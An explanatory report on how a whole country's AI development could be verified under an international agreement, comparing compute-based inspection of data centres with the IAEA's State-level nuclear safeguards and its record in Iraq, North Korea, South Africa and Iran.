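# Whole-State Assessment of National AI Development

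## What it means to assess a whole country's AI development

A whole-state assessment is a judgement about all the relevant activity in a sovereign country, based on every available source. For artificial intelligence, it would have to cover how much computing capacity the country has for building advanced systems, what firms and government agencies there do with it, and whether the country has left anything important out of its own reports. The idea comes from nuclear safeguards, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) draws a yearly conclusion about each country from inspections, outside information and the country's own reports.

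Interest in assessing a whole country's AI development comes from the prospect of international rules. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that governments may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a disadvantage. Countries would make the promises in such an agreement, but inspectors can only visit buildings, many of them owned by private firms, and findings about individual buildings do not automatically establish whether the country as a whole is keeping its promises.

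### How frontier AI is built

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. Such a model is a huge set of numbers called weights. In training, a developer passes vast amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights slightly at each step to improve its predictions. Inference means running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training and inference both need chips that do many calculations in parallel, and developers put thousands of these chips in data centres, which supply power and cooling.

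Analysts often count AI chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). One unit is the computing capacity of a single H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Ten thousand H100s draw roughly 10 megawatts in a data centre, so a million would draw about a gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Analysts measure the work done in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10²⁵ operations. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the computing used in frontier training has doubled about every six months for a decade, which compounds to a millionfold increase.

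Most proposals for international rules regulate AI through this computing. Chips are countable physical objects, and few companies can make them. By the Board's figure, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. By contrast, data and algorithms are easy to copy and take up almost no space, and electricity has many other uses. A rule can set a compute threshold, an amount of computing or computing capacity above which it applies. Baker and colleagues set theirs at thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and add that hundreds of thousands may be more practical.

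*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) openly uses thresholds on training as a proxy for danger, on the grounds that the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to work with a rule against dangerous development itself. A country could therefore respect every threshold and still build something harmful. Verification can establish whether a country follows a rule, but Baker and colleagues treat choosing a good rule as a separate, unsolved problem.

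One firm may own a data centre's building, another may own the chips and rent out time on them as a cloud provider, and a third may train its model there. Baker and colleagues therefore want reports both on who owns large quantities of AI chips and on what the users do with them. They also distinguish the data centre, which is the facility, from the cluster, which is a set of chips under one party's control. Several clusters can share a facility, and a cluster can also span more than one. If inspectors find a violation, they may have to work out whether the cloud provider or its customer is to blame, and whether the government was behind it.

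The firms need not be in the same country either. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent capacity in other jurisdictions to get around checks based on where the hardware is. The Hindustan Times opinion column *The Jensen Huang Panic* recounts that American policy let Chinese developers use advanced chips in data centres outside China, and that Chinese engineers carried hard drives full of model software and training data through Southeast Asian airports. A count of the chips in China would miss that work.

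### Inspecting sites and judging a country

Monitoring is the regular collection of information about an activity. Verification tests a claim against evidence. The claim usually comes in a declaration, which is a country's or firm's own report of what it has, where it is and what it is used for. For Wasil and colleagues, good verification gives reliable warnings before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. Enforcement is what other countries then do about a violation.

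Facility-level monitoring checks each known site against its own records and rules, and gives a separate result for each. At a data centre, an inspector might count the chips, compare the count with the operator's inventory and examine the logs of what the chips ran. Done well, this can establish a lot about that site.

A whole-state assessment reaches a judgement about the country by combining results from known sites with evidence that does not start from a list of those sites: satellite images, customs records of chip imports, power consumption, large purchases and reports from insiders. Wasil and colleagues include all five among the ten methods they review.

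"Whole-state" assessment could also mean judging how a government supervises its own firms. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek translation of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, describes international standard-setting bodies in aviation, shipping and finance that do this rather than inspect companies. For example, the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, examines a country's laws and regulators and puts countries that fall short on a grey list or a black list. Trager proposes a similar body for AI.

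A whole-state assessment is a judgement about a country's AI activity, and an audit of its regulator is at most evidence for that judgement. A country might earn full marks for its AI law and regulator while a data centre runs there without the regulator's knowledge. Another might have hardly any AI regulation and no hidden AI activity.

### Country A

A hypothetical Country A has joined an agreement on AI. Its four AI firms have declared twelve data centres holding a total of 1,000,000 H100e. Under the agreement, a developer needs approval to use more than 100,000 H100e for one training run. Inspectors visit all twelve sites, count the chips and read the logs. Every site passes, because the chips match the inventories and no log shows a job above the limit.

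The national total can still be wrong. One of the firms may own a thirteenth data centre, with another 100,000 H100e, that it never declared and that inspectors had no reason to visit. The twelve accurate results would then add up to 1 million H100e, about 9% less than the country has, and checking those twelve sites more thoroughly would not reveal the gap.

A firm could also exceed the limit without a hidden building. It could link five of its declared sites and train a single model across them, using 60,000 H100e at each. Each site's log would accurately show a job of 60,000, well under the limit, but the whole run would use 300,000, three times the amount that needs approval. Someone would have to compare the five logs and recognise that they record the same job. Wasil and colleagues also name computing spread over several smaller sites as a weakness of monitoring methods that work without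 a country's cooperation.

Inspectors call a declaration correct if what the country or firm declared is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that should have been declared. Country A's declarations are correct but incomplete in both stories, because the firm omitted a site in one and a run in the other. Completeness is much harder to check. To test correctness, an inspector starts from a statement and looks for the thing it describes. To find an omission, the inspector has no statement to start from and has to search the whole country.

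Baker and colleagues build their framework on this division. It breaks verification into four checks, and all four have to succeed.

| What the inspectors must establish | How Country A could fail |
|---|---|
| Declared uses took place as declared | A firm reports weather modelling but trained a language model |
| Declared uses comply with the rules | A firm honestly reports a run of 150,000 H100e that had no approval |
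| Declared clusters have no undeclared large uses | Chips that the operator reports as idle are training a model |
| There are no undeclared large clusters | The thirteenth data centre |

A country that wants to cheat will choose the check it is most likely to get past. Suppose inspectors would catch a false log 90% of the time but a hidden site only 30% of the time. A country that knows this will hide a site, so the whole system has a 30% chance of catching it, however good the inspections of known sites are.

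This reasoning leaves out small violations that add up, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. A firm could run 60,000 H100e of unreported work at its declared sites and another 60,000 at a hidden one, and so exceed the limit of 100,000 with neither part above it. They suggest a buffer, in which each check applies half the limit when a violation could be split between two checks. If a run could be split across twelve sites, the same approach would lower the limit at each to about 8,300 H100e, and inspectors would have to look into a great deal of ordinary work. Adding up each developer's use across all the sites would be less intrusive, but it requires an assessor who can see all twelve at once, and it would miss any use at a site the assessor doesn't know about.

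### The argument in five premises

The case for assessing whole countries runs as follows.

1. What matters is a country's total capability.
2. Inspecting declared sites cannot reveal undeclared ones.
3. AI development leaves traces in several independent sources.
4. An assessor can lawfully obtain those traces.
5. The assessor can combine them into a judgement reliable enough to act on.

Premises 1 and 2 explain why a whole-state assessment is needed, and premises 3 to 5 state that one is feasible. An assessment could therefore be needed even if it is not feasible.

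### No international body does this yet

As of early December 2026, no body assesses a whole country's AI development under an international agreement, and existing organisations have other tasks. The UN's scientific panel on AI, modelled partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, gives governments scientific assessments to use when writing rules, according to TRT World's *UN steps in to help governments regulate AI*. In July 2026 China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization. Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI* describes its purpose in general terms, as work on global AI governance from the viewpoint of the Global South.

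The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue in November. This falls far short of mutual inspection. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes President Trump as saying of the American lead, "I'm not looking to open it up."

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a common framework for AI risks within a year, including independent checks of advanced models. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

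The proposal closest to a verification body is two months older. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), endorsed by 22 political leaders, asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification. The call is not binding and does not create an agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it with the Finnish president. He compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

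## How nuclear inspectors reach a conclusion about a country

The IAEA, to which Støre compared the proposed institution, uses checks called safeguards to verify that countries keep their nuclear material out of weapons. The materials that matter are uranium and plutonium. Uranium straight from the ground will not make a bomb, so a country must first enrich it, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Alternatively, the country can irradiate uranium in a reactor, which turns some of it into plutonium, and then separate the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing. Both options need specialised plants, and much of the IAEA's method is working out which steps a given country could take and looking for signs of them.

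Most countries have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the country's territory, or under its jurisdiction or control anywhere else. That includes material the country has not declared. For many years inspectors still concentrated on declared sites, and the IAEA changed its approach only after Iraq's secret weapons programme, which it had missed, came to light in 1991. Its Board of Governors, on which member countries sit, then reaffirmed the IAEA's right to ensure that all peaceful nuclear material is under safeguards. In 1995 the Board repeated that the system should test whether countries' declarations are complete as well as correct.

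Since 2004 the IAEA has used the name "State-level concept" for its practice of planning and evaluating safeguards for a country's nuclear activities as a whole. It set out the practice in a report to its Board, *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013). Governments had many questions, which the IAEA answered at much greater length in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). The concept is a way of using the legal powers that each country's agreement already contains, and both documents stress that it creates no new ones.

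For every country with a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA pursues the same three general objectives:

- to detect any diversion of declared nuclear material, meaning its removal from peaceful use, at declared sites;
- to detect any undeclared production or processing of nuclear material at declared sites;
- to detect any undeclared nuclear material or activities in the country as a whole.

These objectives have close counterparts in AI. If a firm in Country A trains a model on chips it reports as idle, that resembles undeclared production at a declared site. The thirteenth data centre resembles undeclared activity in the country as a whole.

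### Listing the routes to a weapon

"Detect any undeclared activity" is too vague an instruction for an inspector, so the IAEA makes it specific through acquisition path analysis. The agency lists the technically plausible ways a country could obtain material for a nuclear explosive and breaks each into steps.

A hypothetical Country B has a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor, the pair of facilities the IAEA uses in its example. One path to plutonium would have four steps.

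| Step | Where it happens | General objective |
|---|---|---|
| Remove declared uranium from the conversion plant | Declared site | Detect diversion of declared material |
| Shape the uranium into targets for the reactor | Hidden workshop | Detect undeclared activity in the country as a whole |
| Irradiate the targets to produce plutonium | Declared reactor | Detect undeclared production at a declared site |
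| Separate the plutonium from the targets | Hidden plant | Detect undeclared activity in the country as a whole |

The IAEA sets a technical objective for each step, which is to detect that step. Country B would have to complete all four steps undetected, so inspectors get four opportunities. If they had a 30% chance of detecting each step, and the chances were independent, they would detect at least one step about 76% of the time. Real chances are unlikely to be fully independent, because a government that hides one step well will probably hide the others well too. Still, the calculation shows why the IAEA looks at whole paths, since modest checks on several steps can be as effective as one excellent check on a single step.

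The analysis covers only nuclear material, not the rest of the work of building a bomb or whether a country wants one. Inspectors have more paths to check in a country with a large nuclear industry than in one with none, whatever other governments think of either country's intentions.

Paths differ in how long they would take. Between 2019 and 2023 the IAEA worked to make its estimates of these times more consistent across countries (*Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, 2025). Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped it define a model secret plant, with standard times for processing one "significant quantity" of nuclear material. That is roughly the amount at which the IAEA can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The experts also specified the industry, equipment and knowledge a country would need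 to build and run such a plant.

Analysts use these standards to classify each path as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more). The IAEA checks more often and more intensively for short paths and for paths that involve sensitive material such as separated plutonium. It keeps long paths on the list but spends less effort on them.

### From ranked objectives to a yearly plan

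The IAEA cannot pursue every technical objective equally hard, so it ranks them. It considers how capable the country is of following the path, how close the material at that step is to being usable in a weapon, how well inspectors can detect the step, and how many paths the objective covers. In Country B, a search for hidden reprocessing would rank high on the last factor, because the country would need reprocessing whether it irradiated secret targets or took spent fuel out of the reactor.

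The IAEA then chooses methods for meeting each objective. For detecting hidden reprocessing in a country with one reactor, it suggested three in 2013: visits to places outside the usual inspection routine, samples of dust and residues from research institutes, and a review of what is known about the country's research. Where it can, it names more than one method for each objective, so that it can compare costs and switch if one fails. The objectives and methods make up an internal document called the State-level safeguards approach. The IAEA turns this into an annual plan of inspections and desk work, which it updates when something unexpected turns up.

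Under the older system, inspectors worked from a fixed list of activities for each type of facility. The IAEA conceded in 2014 that the list had focused attention on completing the activities rather than on what they were meant to detect. The older system did have the advantage of being measurable. At declared sites, the IAEA aims for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the material and the type of inspection. It also sets deadlines for detecting a sudden diversion, from one month for separated plutonium to one year for natural uranium.

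For undeclared activity, the IAEA planned in 2014 to specify the effort only "in more general terms". Under the procedure it completed in 2024, it also sets performance targets for the hidden steps on a path, and meets them through visits and analysis at headquarters. These targets are harder to calibrate than targets for checking declared material. An inspector who weighs a random sample of declared containers can calculate the chance of missing a false one, but there is no list of hidden workshops to sample.

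The IAEA's judgement about a whole country also affects how much it inspects that country. Where it has not yet reached a conclusion about undeclared activity, the annual plan has to cover every technical objective on every plausible path. Where it has found no sign of such activity, the plan can cover only some of these objectives each year. In 2014 the 53 countries with tailored approaches, all of which had this favourable finding, held 75% of the world's safeguarded nuclear material and used about half of the safeguards budget. The 55 countries with only a comprehensive agreement held 2% of the material and used more than 20% of the budget. These figures overstate the savings, since one large facility is usually cheaper to inspect per tonne than many small ones. The IAEA later reported that the newer procedure had reduced the number of yearly visits or left it unchanged in almost all countries.

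### Six facts about the country

Two countries with identical reactors can end up with different plans, because the IAEA also takes State-specific factors into account. There are six, and the IAEA allows itself no others:

- the type of safeguards agreement in force and the kind of conclusion that the IAEA has drawn about the country;
- the country's nuclear industry and related technical capabilities;
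- the technical capabilities of the national or regional authority that keeps account of nuclear material;
- the IAEA's ability to use certain methods there, such as remote monitoring or unannounced inspections;
- the nature and scope of the country's cooperation with the IAEA;
- the IAEA's own experience of working there.

The country's industry and capabilities largely determine the acquisition paths. Cooperation and experience mainly affect how often inspectors visit and what they do there. Experience includes mundane problems, such as power cuts that disable cameras or delays in shipping samples.

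The IAEA describes all six factors as factual and excludes political considerations. This is harder to accept for "cooperation" than for the number of reactors in a country, because a judgment about cooperation could become a judgment about how far the IAEA trusts the government. The IAEA therefore ties cooperation to things it can record, such as whether reports arrive on time, whether inspectors get their visas and how quickly the government answers questions.

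The IAEA considers the national authority's capabilities because good national records can reduce its work. Inspectors may use the authority's data or inspect jointly with it, but they keep the right to make their own measurements.

### Three streams of information

The IAEA sorts its information about a country into three categories: what the country reports, what the IAEA gathers through its own activities, and everything else.

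The country's own reports are by far the largest source of information by volume. In 2014 the IAEA was receiving about 700,000 entries a year in reports on nuclear material, along with about 2,100 declarations under the Additional Protocol, an optional second agreement that gives the agency wider access. Staff check the reports against each other. If one country records a shipment of uranium to another, the second should have recorded its arrival, and if a country declares joint research, its partner should have declared it too. The IAEA also compares countries' uranium inventories with its own directory of radiotherapy centres, because radiotherapy machines can contain depleted uranium as shielding.

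The IAEA carries out its own inspections and measurements, and it uses surveillance cameras and seals that show whether someone has opened a container. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories check whether the particles on the cloths match the work the country has declared. In 2025 the IAEA made nearly 3,000 verification visits, collected nearly 1,000 samples and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

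The IAEA also uses scientific papers, patents, company websites, trade data, satellite images and tips. It acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025. Other governments volunteer information, including intelligence and reports of suspicious attempts to buy equipment. This information is a very small share of the total, and the IAEA is wary of it because some tips have proved accurate and others have not. It is still disproportionately important, because the first hint of a hidden plant may well come from a tip.

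Each country with a safeguards agreement has a State evaluation group at IAEA headquarters, led by a country officer and staffed with relevant experts. The same group analyses the acquisition paths, writes the tailored approach and the annual plan, and evaluates the results. Its main task is to check whether everything the IAEA knows about the country is consistent. The country's declaration in effect describes its entire nuclear programme, and every measurement, photograph and journal article should fit that description. The group has to follow up anything that does not fit, whether it is an anomaly, a question or an inconsistency.

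When one group does all of this, its members may be slow to see what their own plan misses, and after years of watching one country they may settle into a fixed view of it. The IAEA tries to counter both problems with structured methods of analysis and several layers of review by people outside the group.

### One anomaly from start to finish

Suppose Country B has both a comprehensive agreement and the Additional Protocol. In March an analyst at the IAEA buys a satellite image of the reactor site and notices a building missing from Country B's declared site map.

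The analyst first checks whether the image shows the right site and whether the building could be newer than the map. Once the image passes these checks, it goes to the evaluation group, which considers what the building might be for. It could be a canteen, but a shielded building beside a reactor could also be used to separate plutonium. That is the last step on Country B's path, so the group treats the question as urgent.

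The group then looks at the other streams. The conversion plant's accounts balance, and the cameras at the reactor show nothing unusual. But two scientists from the site have published an article about dissolving irradiated uranium, and Country B has reported no such work. Neither the article nor the image proves much alone, but together they suggest one activity that is missing from the declaration.

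In April the IAEA writes to Country B's nuclear authority, since it always starts by asking the country concerned. The authority replies that the building is a new laboratory that makes medical isotopes. It says its staff forgot to update the map, and that the experiments used a few grams of uranium that they should have reported. This explanation fits all the evidence, but so does a small trial of reprocessing.

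To separate the two, the group adds a visit to the annual plan. Inspectors arrive at short notice in June, look round the laboratory and take swipe samples.

In one version of the story, the samples contain only what the medical work would leave behind. Country B corrects its map and its inventory, and the group records in its State evaluation report how it resolved the anomaly. The head of the responsible division approves the report, and a departmental committee reviews it and recommends a conclusion to the Director General. The Director General reports the findings for all countries to the Board, which then authorises a public statement that does not mention the building.

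In another version, the laboratory finds plutonium that the medical work could not have produced. The IAEA first checks for a mislabelled sample, a laboratory error and contamination from elsewhere. If none of these explains the result, inspectors go back to Country B with harder questions. At the end of the year, the IAEA may still be able to conclude that Country B's declared material stayed in peaceful use. But it cannot conclude this about all of Country B's material while the doubt about undeclared activity remains, and the Director General can take the matter to the Board.

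### What the Additional Protocol adds

The inspectors could enter the laboratory in June because Country B had accepted the Additional Protocol. Without it, the IAEA could still have bought the image, read the article and asked for an explanation. If it found the explanation inadequate, the comprehensive agreement would have allowed a special inspection, but the IAEA would not have had the simpler option of visiting any building on the site at short notice.

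The Board approved the model text of the protocol in 1997, and each country decides whether to accept it. A country that accepts it has to give the IAEA information about, and access to, every part of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste. It also has to declare nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors get short-notice access to all buildings on a nuclear site, may collect environmental samples outside declared locations, and receive multiple-entry visas.

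A comprehensive agreement already obliges the IAEA to check that a country's declarations are complete. The protocol leaves that duty unchanged and supplies much of the means to carry it out. The IAEA concludes that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use only where both agreements are in force. Elsewhere its conclusion covers only declared material, because without the protocol's measures it cannot give credible assurance that nothing undeclared exists. If an AI agreement required an assessor to judge whole countries but gave it access only to declared data centres, the assessor would likewise be unable to give credible assurance about undeclared activity.

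### What the broader conclusion asserts

The IAEA's most favourable finding, called the broader conclusion, is that all nuclear material in a country remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA bases this on finding no indication that anyone had diverted declared material and no indication of undeclared material or activities in the country as a whole. Before drawing the conclusion, it must have carried out enough checks, evaluated everything it knows about the country and dealt with every anomaly.

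"No indication" is weaker than proof that a country has no hidden programme. The IAEA offers "credible assurance" and states that absolute assurance is impossible. The strength of that assurance depends on how likely the IAEA was to find a hidden programme if there was one. Suppose that 5 out of 100 countries had a hidden programme, and that the IAEA would expose 3 of them and never raise a false alarm. It would then clear 97 countries and be wrong about 2. If it would expose only 1, it would clear 99 and be wrong about 4. The IAEA would publish the same sentence in both cases, because it attaches no probability to its conclusion.

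The IAEA reconsiders the broader conclusion every year and can decline to renew it. Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* says the United Arab Emirates received it for the fourth year in a row in the report for 2025. The article describes it as confirmation that all "declared" material remains in peaceful use, but that is the usual wording of the narrower conclusion, which leaves open whether a country has a secret plant. The mistake is easy to make because the two conclusions differ by a single word.

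### How many countries get which conclusion

The IAEA had tailored approaches in place for 53 countries in 2014 and for 132 by the end of 2019. By mid-2025 it had written or revised 45 of them under its newer procedure, all for countries with the broader conclusion.

An approach is only a plan, and many countries that have one do not have the broader conclusion. *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* (2026), from the Egyptian outlet Elbalad News, reports the results of the IAEA's statement for 2025, which covers 190 countries.

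| Agreements in force | Countries | The IAEA's conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities; evaluation of undeclared activity continues |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
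| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated exemption for countries with little nuclear material | 11 | None |
| Agreement covering specified items only | 3 | The items covered remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary agreement of a recognised nuclear-weapon country | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreement allows |

The statement treats Iran separately, and adding it gives the total. About four in ten countries with a comprehensive agreement therefore have the broader conclusion. A country needs the protocol to receive this conclusion, but the protocol does not guarantee it. Another 63 countries have the protocol but are still under evaluation. Progress is slow, and the IAEA had also drawn the broader conclusion for 75 countries in 2024, including Morocco for the first time.

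The five countries in the last row are the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. The IAEA makes no judgement about any of them as a whole. It checks material only in facilities that it selects from those they offer. In 2024 there were ten such facilities across the five countries, according to a table by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA). The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, have therefore never been subject to the kind of assessment for which the IAEA is cited as a model.

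## What the nuclear record shows about whole-country conclusions

The IAEA began judging whole countries after its inspections of individual sites failed in Iraq. The main cases since then differ in what evidence first raised suspicion and what evidence settled it.

| Case | What raised the suspicion | What settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, before 1991 | The aftermath of the Gulf War | Inspections that the UN Security Council imposed on a defeated country |
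| North Korea, 1992 | Samples that contradicted the declaration, then American satellite images | Nothing at the time, because North Korea refused access |
| South Africa, 1991–1993 | Years of uranium enrichment outside safeguards | Old operating records and the government's own admission |
| Iran, from 2002 | Iranian exiles, later tips from governments | Visits and samples for past work; nothing yet for today's uranium stock |
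| Iraq, 2002–2003 | An American intelligence estimate | Inspections before the invasion and searches after it |

### Iraq passed its inspections

In its statement for 1990, the IAEA reported no sign that anyone had diverted a significant amount of safeguarded nuclear material. Mayhew, in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*, notes that this wording had hardly changed since 1979. Iraq was meanwhile trying to enrich uranium with electromagnets, centrifuges, lasers and chemical methods, and had separated plutonium in a laboratory. By one estimate, it could have had a weapon by autumn 1993. The IAEA's statement covered only material under safeguards, so it gave no information about the secret programme.

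*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that Iraq did some of its secret nuclear work in buildings next to declared facilities. Baker attributes the discovery of this work entirely to the American-led coalition's victory in the 1991 war, while Mayhew also credits satellite images with a large part. Both agree that site inspections had not exposed the programme.

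Foreign intelligence had not exposed Iraq's secret nuclear program in time either. The diplomats who negotiated the comprehensive safeguards agreements around 1970 had apparently expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them, and Baker says Iraq disproved this. An assessor who combined the IAEA's inspections with whatever intelligence governments chose to share might therefore have cleared Iraq too.

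### North Korea and South Africa

After its comprehensive agreement took effect in 1992, North Korea declared a small amount of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single round of reprocessing. The composition of plutonium and its waste changes with age, so laboratories can estimate when they were separated. The IAEA's samples suggested several rounds, and therefore more plutonium than North Korea had declared. American satellite images then suggested a hidden store for the waste.

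The IAEA asked to visit, and North Korea refused. Inspectors had enough evidence to reject North Korea's declaration but could not work out how much plutonium was missing. Diplomacy also failed. Several years before it had a bomb, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The checks worked in this case because they gave other governments more than a decade's warning, but those governments could not use it to stop North Korea from getting a bomb.

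South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 after years of enriching uranium outside safeguards, and it wanted the IAEA to believe its declarations. The IAEA's member countries asked for a check that South Africa's declared inventory was complete. Inspectors used old operating records to work out how much enriched uranium the country should have produced, and compared the result with what it had declared. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The IAEA found no indication that the inventory was incomplete.

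The South African case shows that an assessor can check completeness after the fact if the government opens its records. It is weaker evidence about countries with something to hide, because the weapons programme became public when de Klerk announced it. An assessor of AI development who arrived after a country had been buying chips for ten years would have to reconstruct its history in a similar way, and would need similar cooperation.

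### Iran before and after inspectors lost access

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed two undeclared nuclear sites, including a large enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. Inspectors confirmed in 2003 that the plant existed. Iran then applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, and again from January 2016 to February 2021, according to a report from the IAEA (2025).

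During the second period, the IAEA investigated four places that Iran had never declared. Inspectors visited three of them in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at each (IAEA 2025). They did not visit the fourth, because Iran had cleared and levelled it so thoroughly that samples would have been useless.

Tips from other governments had led the IAEA to at least some of these places. Iran accused Israel of supplying false information, according to VOV World's *Iran rejects IAEA report on nuclear activities*. But the IAEA had collected the particles itself, so their value as evidence did not depend on whether the tips were honest. In its official reply, Iran blamed sabotage for the contamination.

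In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that three of the locations had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). The finding came more than twenty years after the programme ended. An AI assessor would have to be much faster, because if the computing used in frontier training keeps doubling every six months, it will grow sixteenfold during a delay of only two years.

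On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, the United States joined on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. Iran suspended cooperation. In September it agreed to procedures for resuming inspections, but it cancelled that agreement ten weeks later, and new American and Israeli attacks in February 2026 stopped the IAEA's work again.

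The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) shows how much knowledge the agency lost. The agency estimates that on the day the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, close to the weapons-grade level of roughly 90%. With further enrichment, that would be enough for ten weapons. A year later, the agency could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium, and it did not know exactly where one of the four declared enrichment plants was.

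In February 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its enriched uranium. The agency asked to check what was inside, but Iran did not let it in. The vehicles could have been moving uranium or clearing rubble, and more images would not necessarily show which.

The IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China voted against and can veto any action there. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that, as of mid-November, inspectors had still visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. The IAEA could no longer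 draw even the narrower of its two conclusions, that Iran's declared material remained in peaceful use.

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA argues that the bombing has made safe access impossible, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Western governments reply that the IAEA sees no technical obstacle. Iran also objects that the United States could use inspectors' information to choose its next targets, according to *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from the partisan Iranian outlet ABNA24. A government that feared attacks on its data centres could object to declaring their locations for the same reason.

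### The opposite error in 2002

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. An important piece of evidence for the programme was Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but specialists at the Department of Energy thought Iraq more likely wanted them for something else.

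Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after almost four years away. In March 2003 the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The IAEA also quickly found that documents appearing to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger were "not authentic", which Mayhew cites in the agency's defence. A separate UN team looking for chemical and biological weapons had found no stockpiles but still had unanswered questions. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks after ElBaradei's report. American-led searchers later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

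The estimate was itself a whole-country assessment, made by agencies with far more satellites, spies and money than the IAEA. Their many sources did not prevent them from being wrong, partly because analysts interpreted ambiguous evidence based on the same belief that Iraq was again hiding weapons. Inspectors could check the allegations by visiting the places they named.

Governments still had some reason to doubt the 2003 finding of "no evidence" in Iraq, since inspectors had also reported nothing wrong there before 1991. But in 2003, unlike before 1991, inspectors could search almost anywhere and test specific claims. An assessor that finds nothing therefore has to report where it was able to look.

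### How much a clean record proves

Baker compared the records of three kinds of nuclear verification: IAEA safeguards, the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, and the monitoring of nuclear test bans. In each kind, the strongest widely used system had no known major failure. It faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations and detected them all. For example, the test-ban sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

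Weaker systems did worse. Under comprehensive agreements without the Additional Protocol, the IAEA missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, weapons-related research in Yugoslavia, and purchases by South Korea. It did not conclude that a building in Syria had very likely been a reactor until several years after Israel bombed it. Even so, no country has acquired nuclear weapons while party to the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, although seven pursued them.

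The contrast supports giving an assessor strong powers, but it is weak evidence of how often the strongest system would catch a violator. Baker calls the Additional Protocol "nearly untested". He knows of no country that tried to build or run a secret plant for producing nuclear material while applying it. The protocol may have deterred such attempts, but it is also voluntary, so countries that plan to cheat may decline it.

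Iran is the one partial test, and Baker counts it as a success because the IAEA used its powers under the protocol to find undeclared activity. The success looks smaller because the IAEA later assessed that the programme mostly took place before Iran first applied the protocol. Inspectors therefore found the remains of old work rather than catching a secret programme while it was running.

A perfect score is also easy to get when there are few cases. A system that catches only half of violators would have a perfect score half the time after one case, and about 12% of the time after three.

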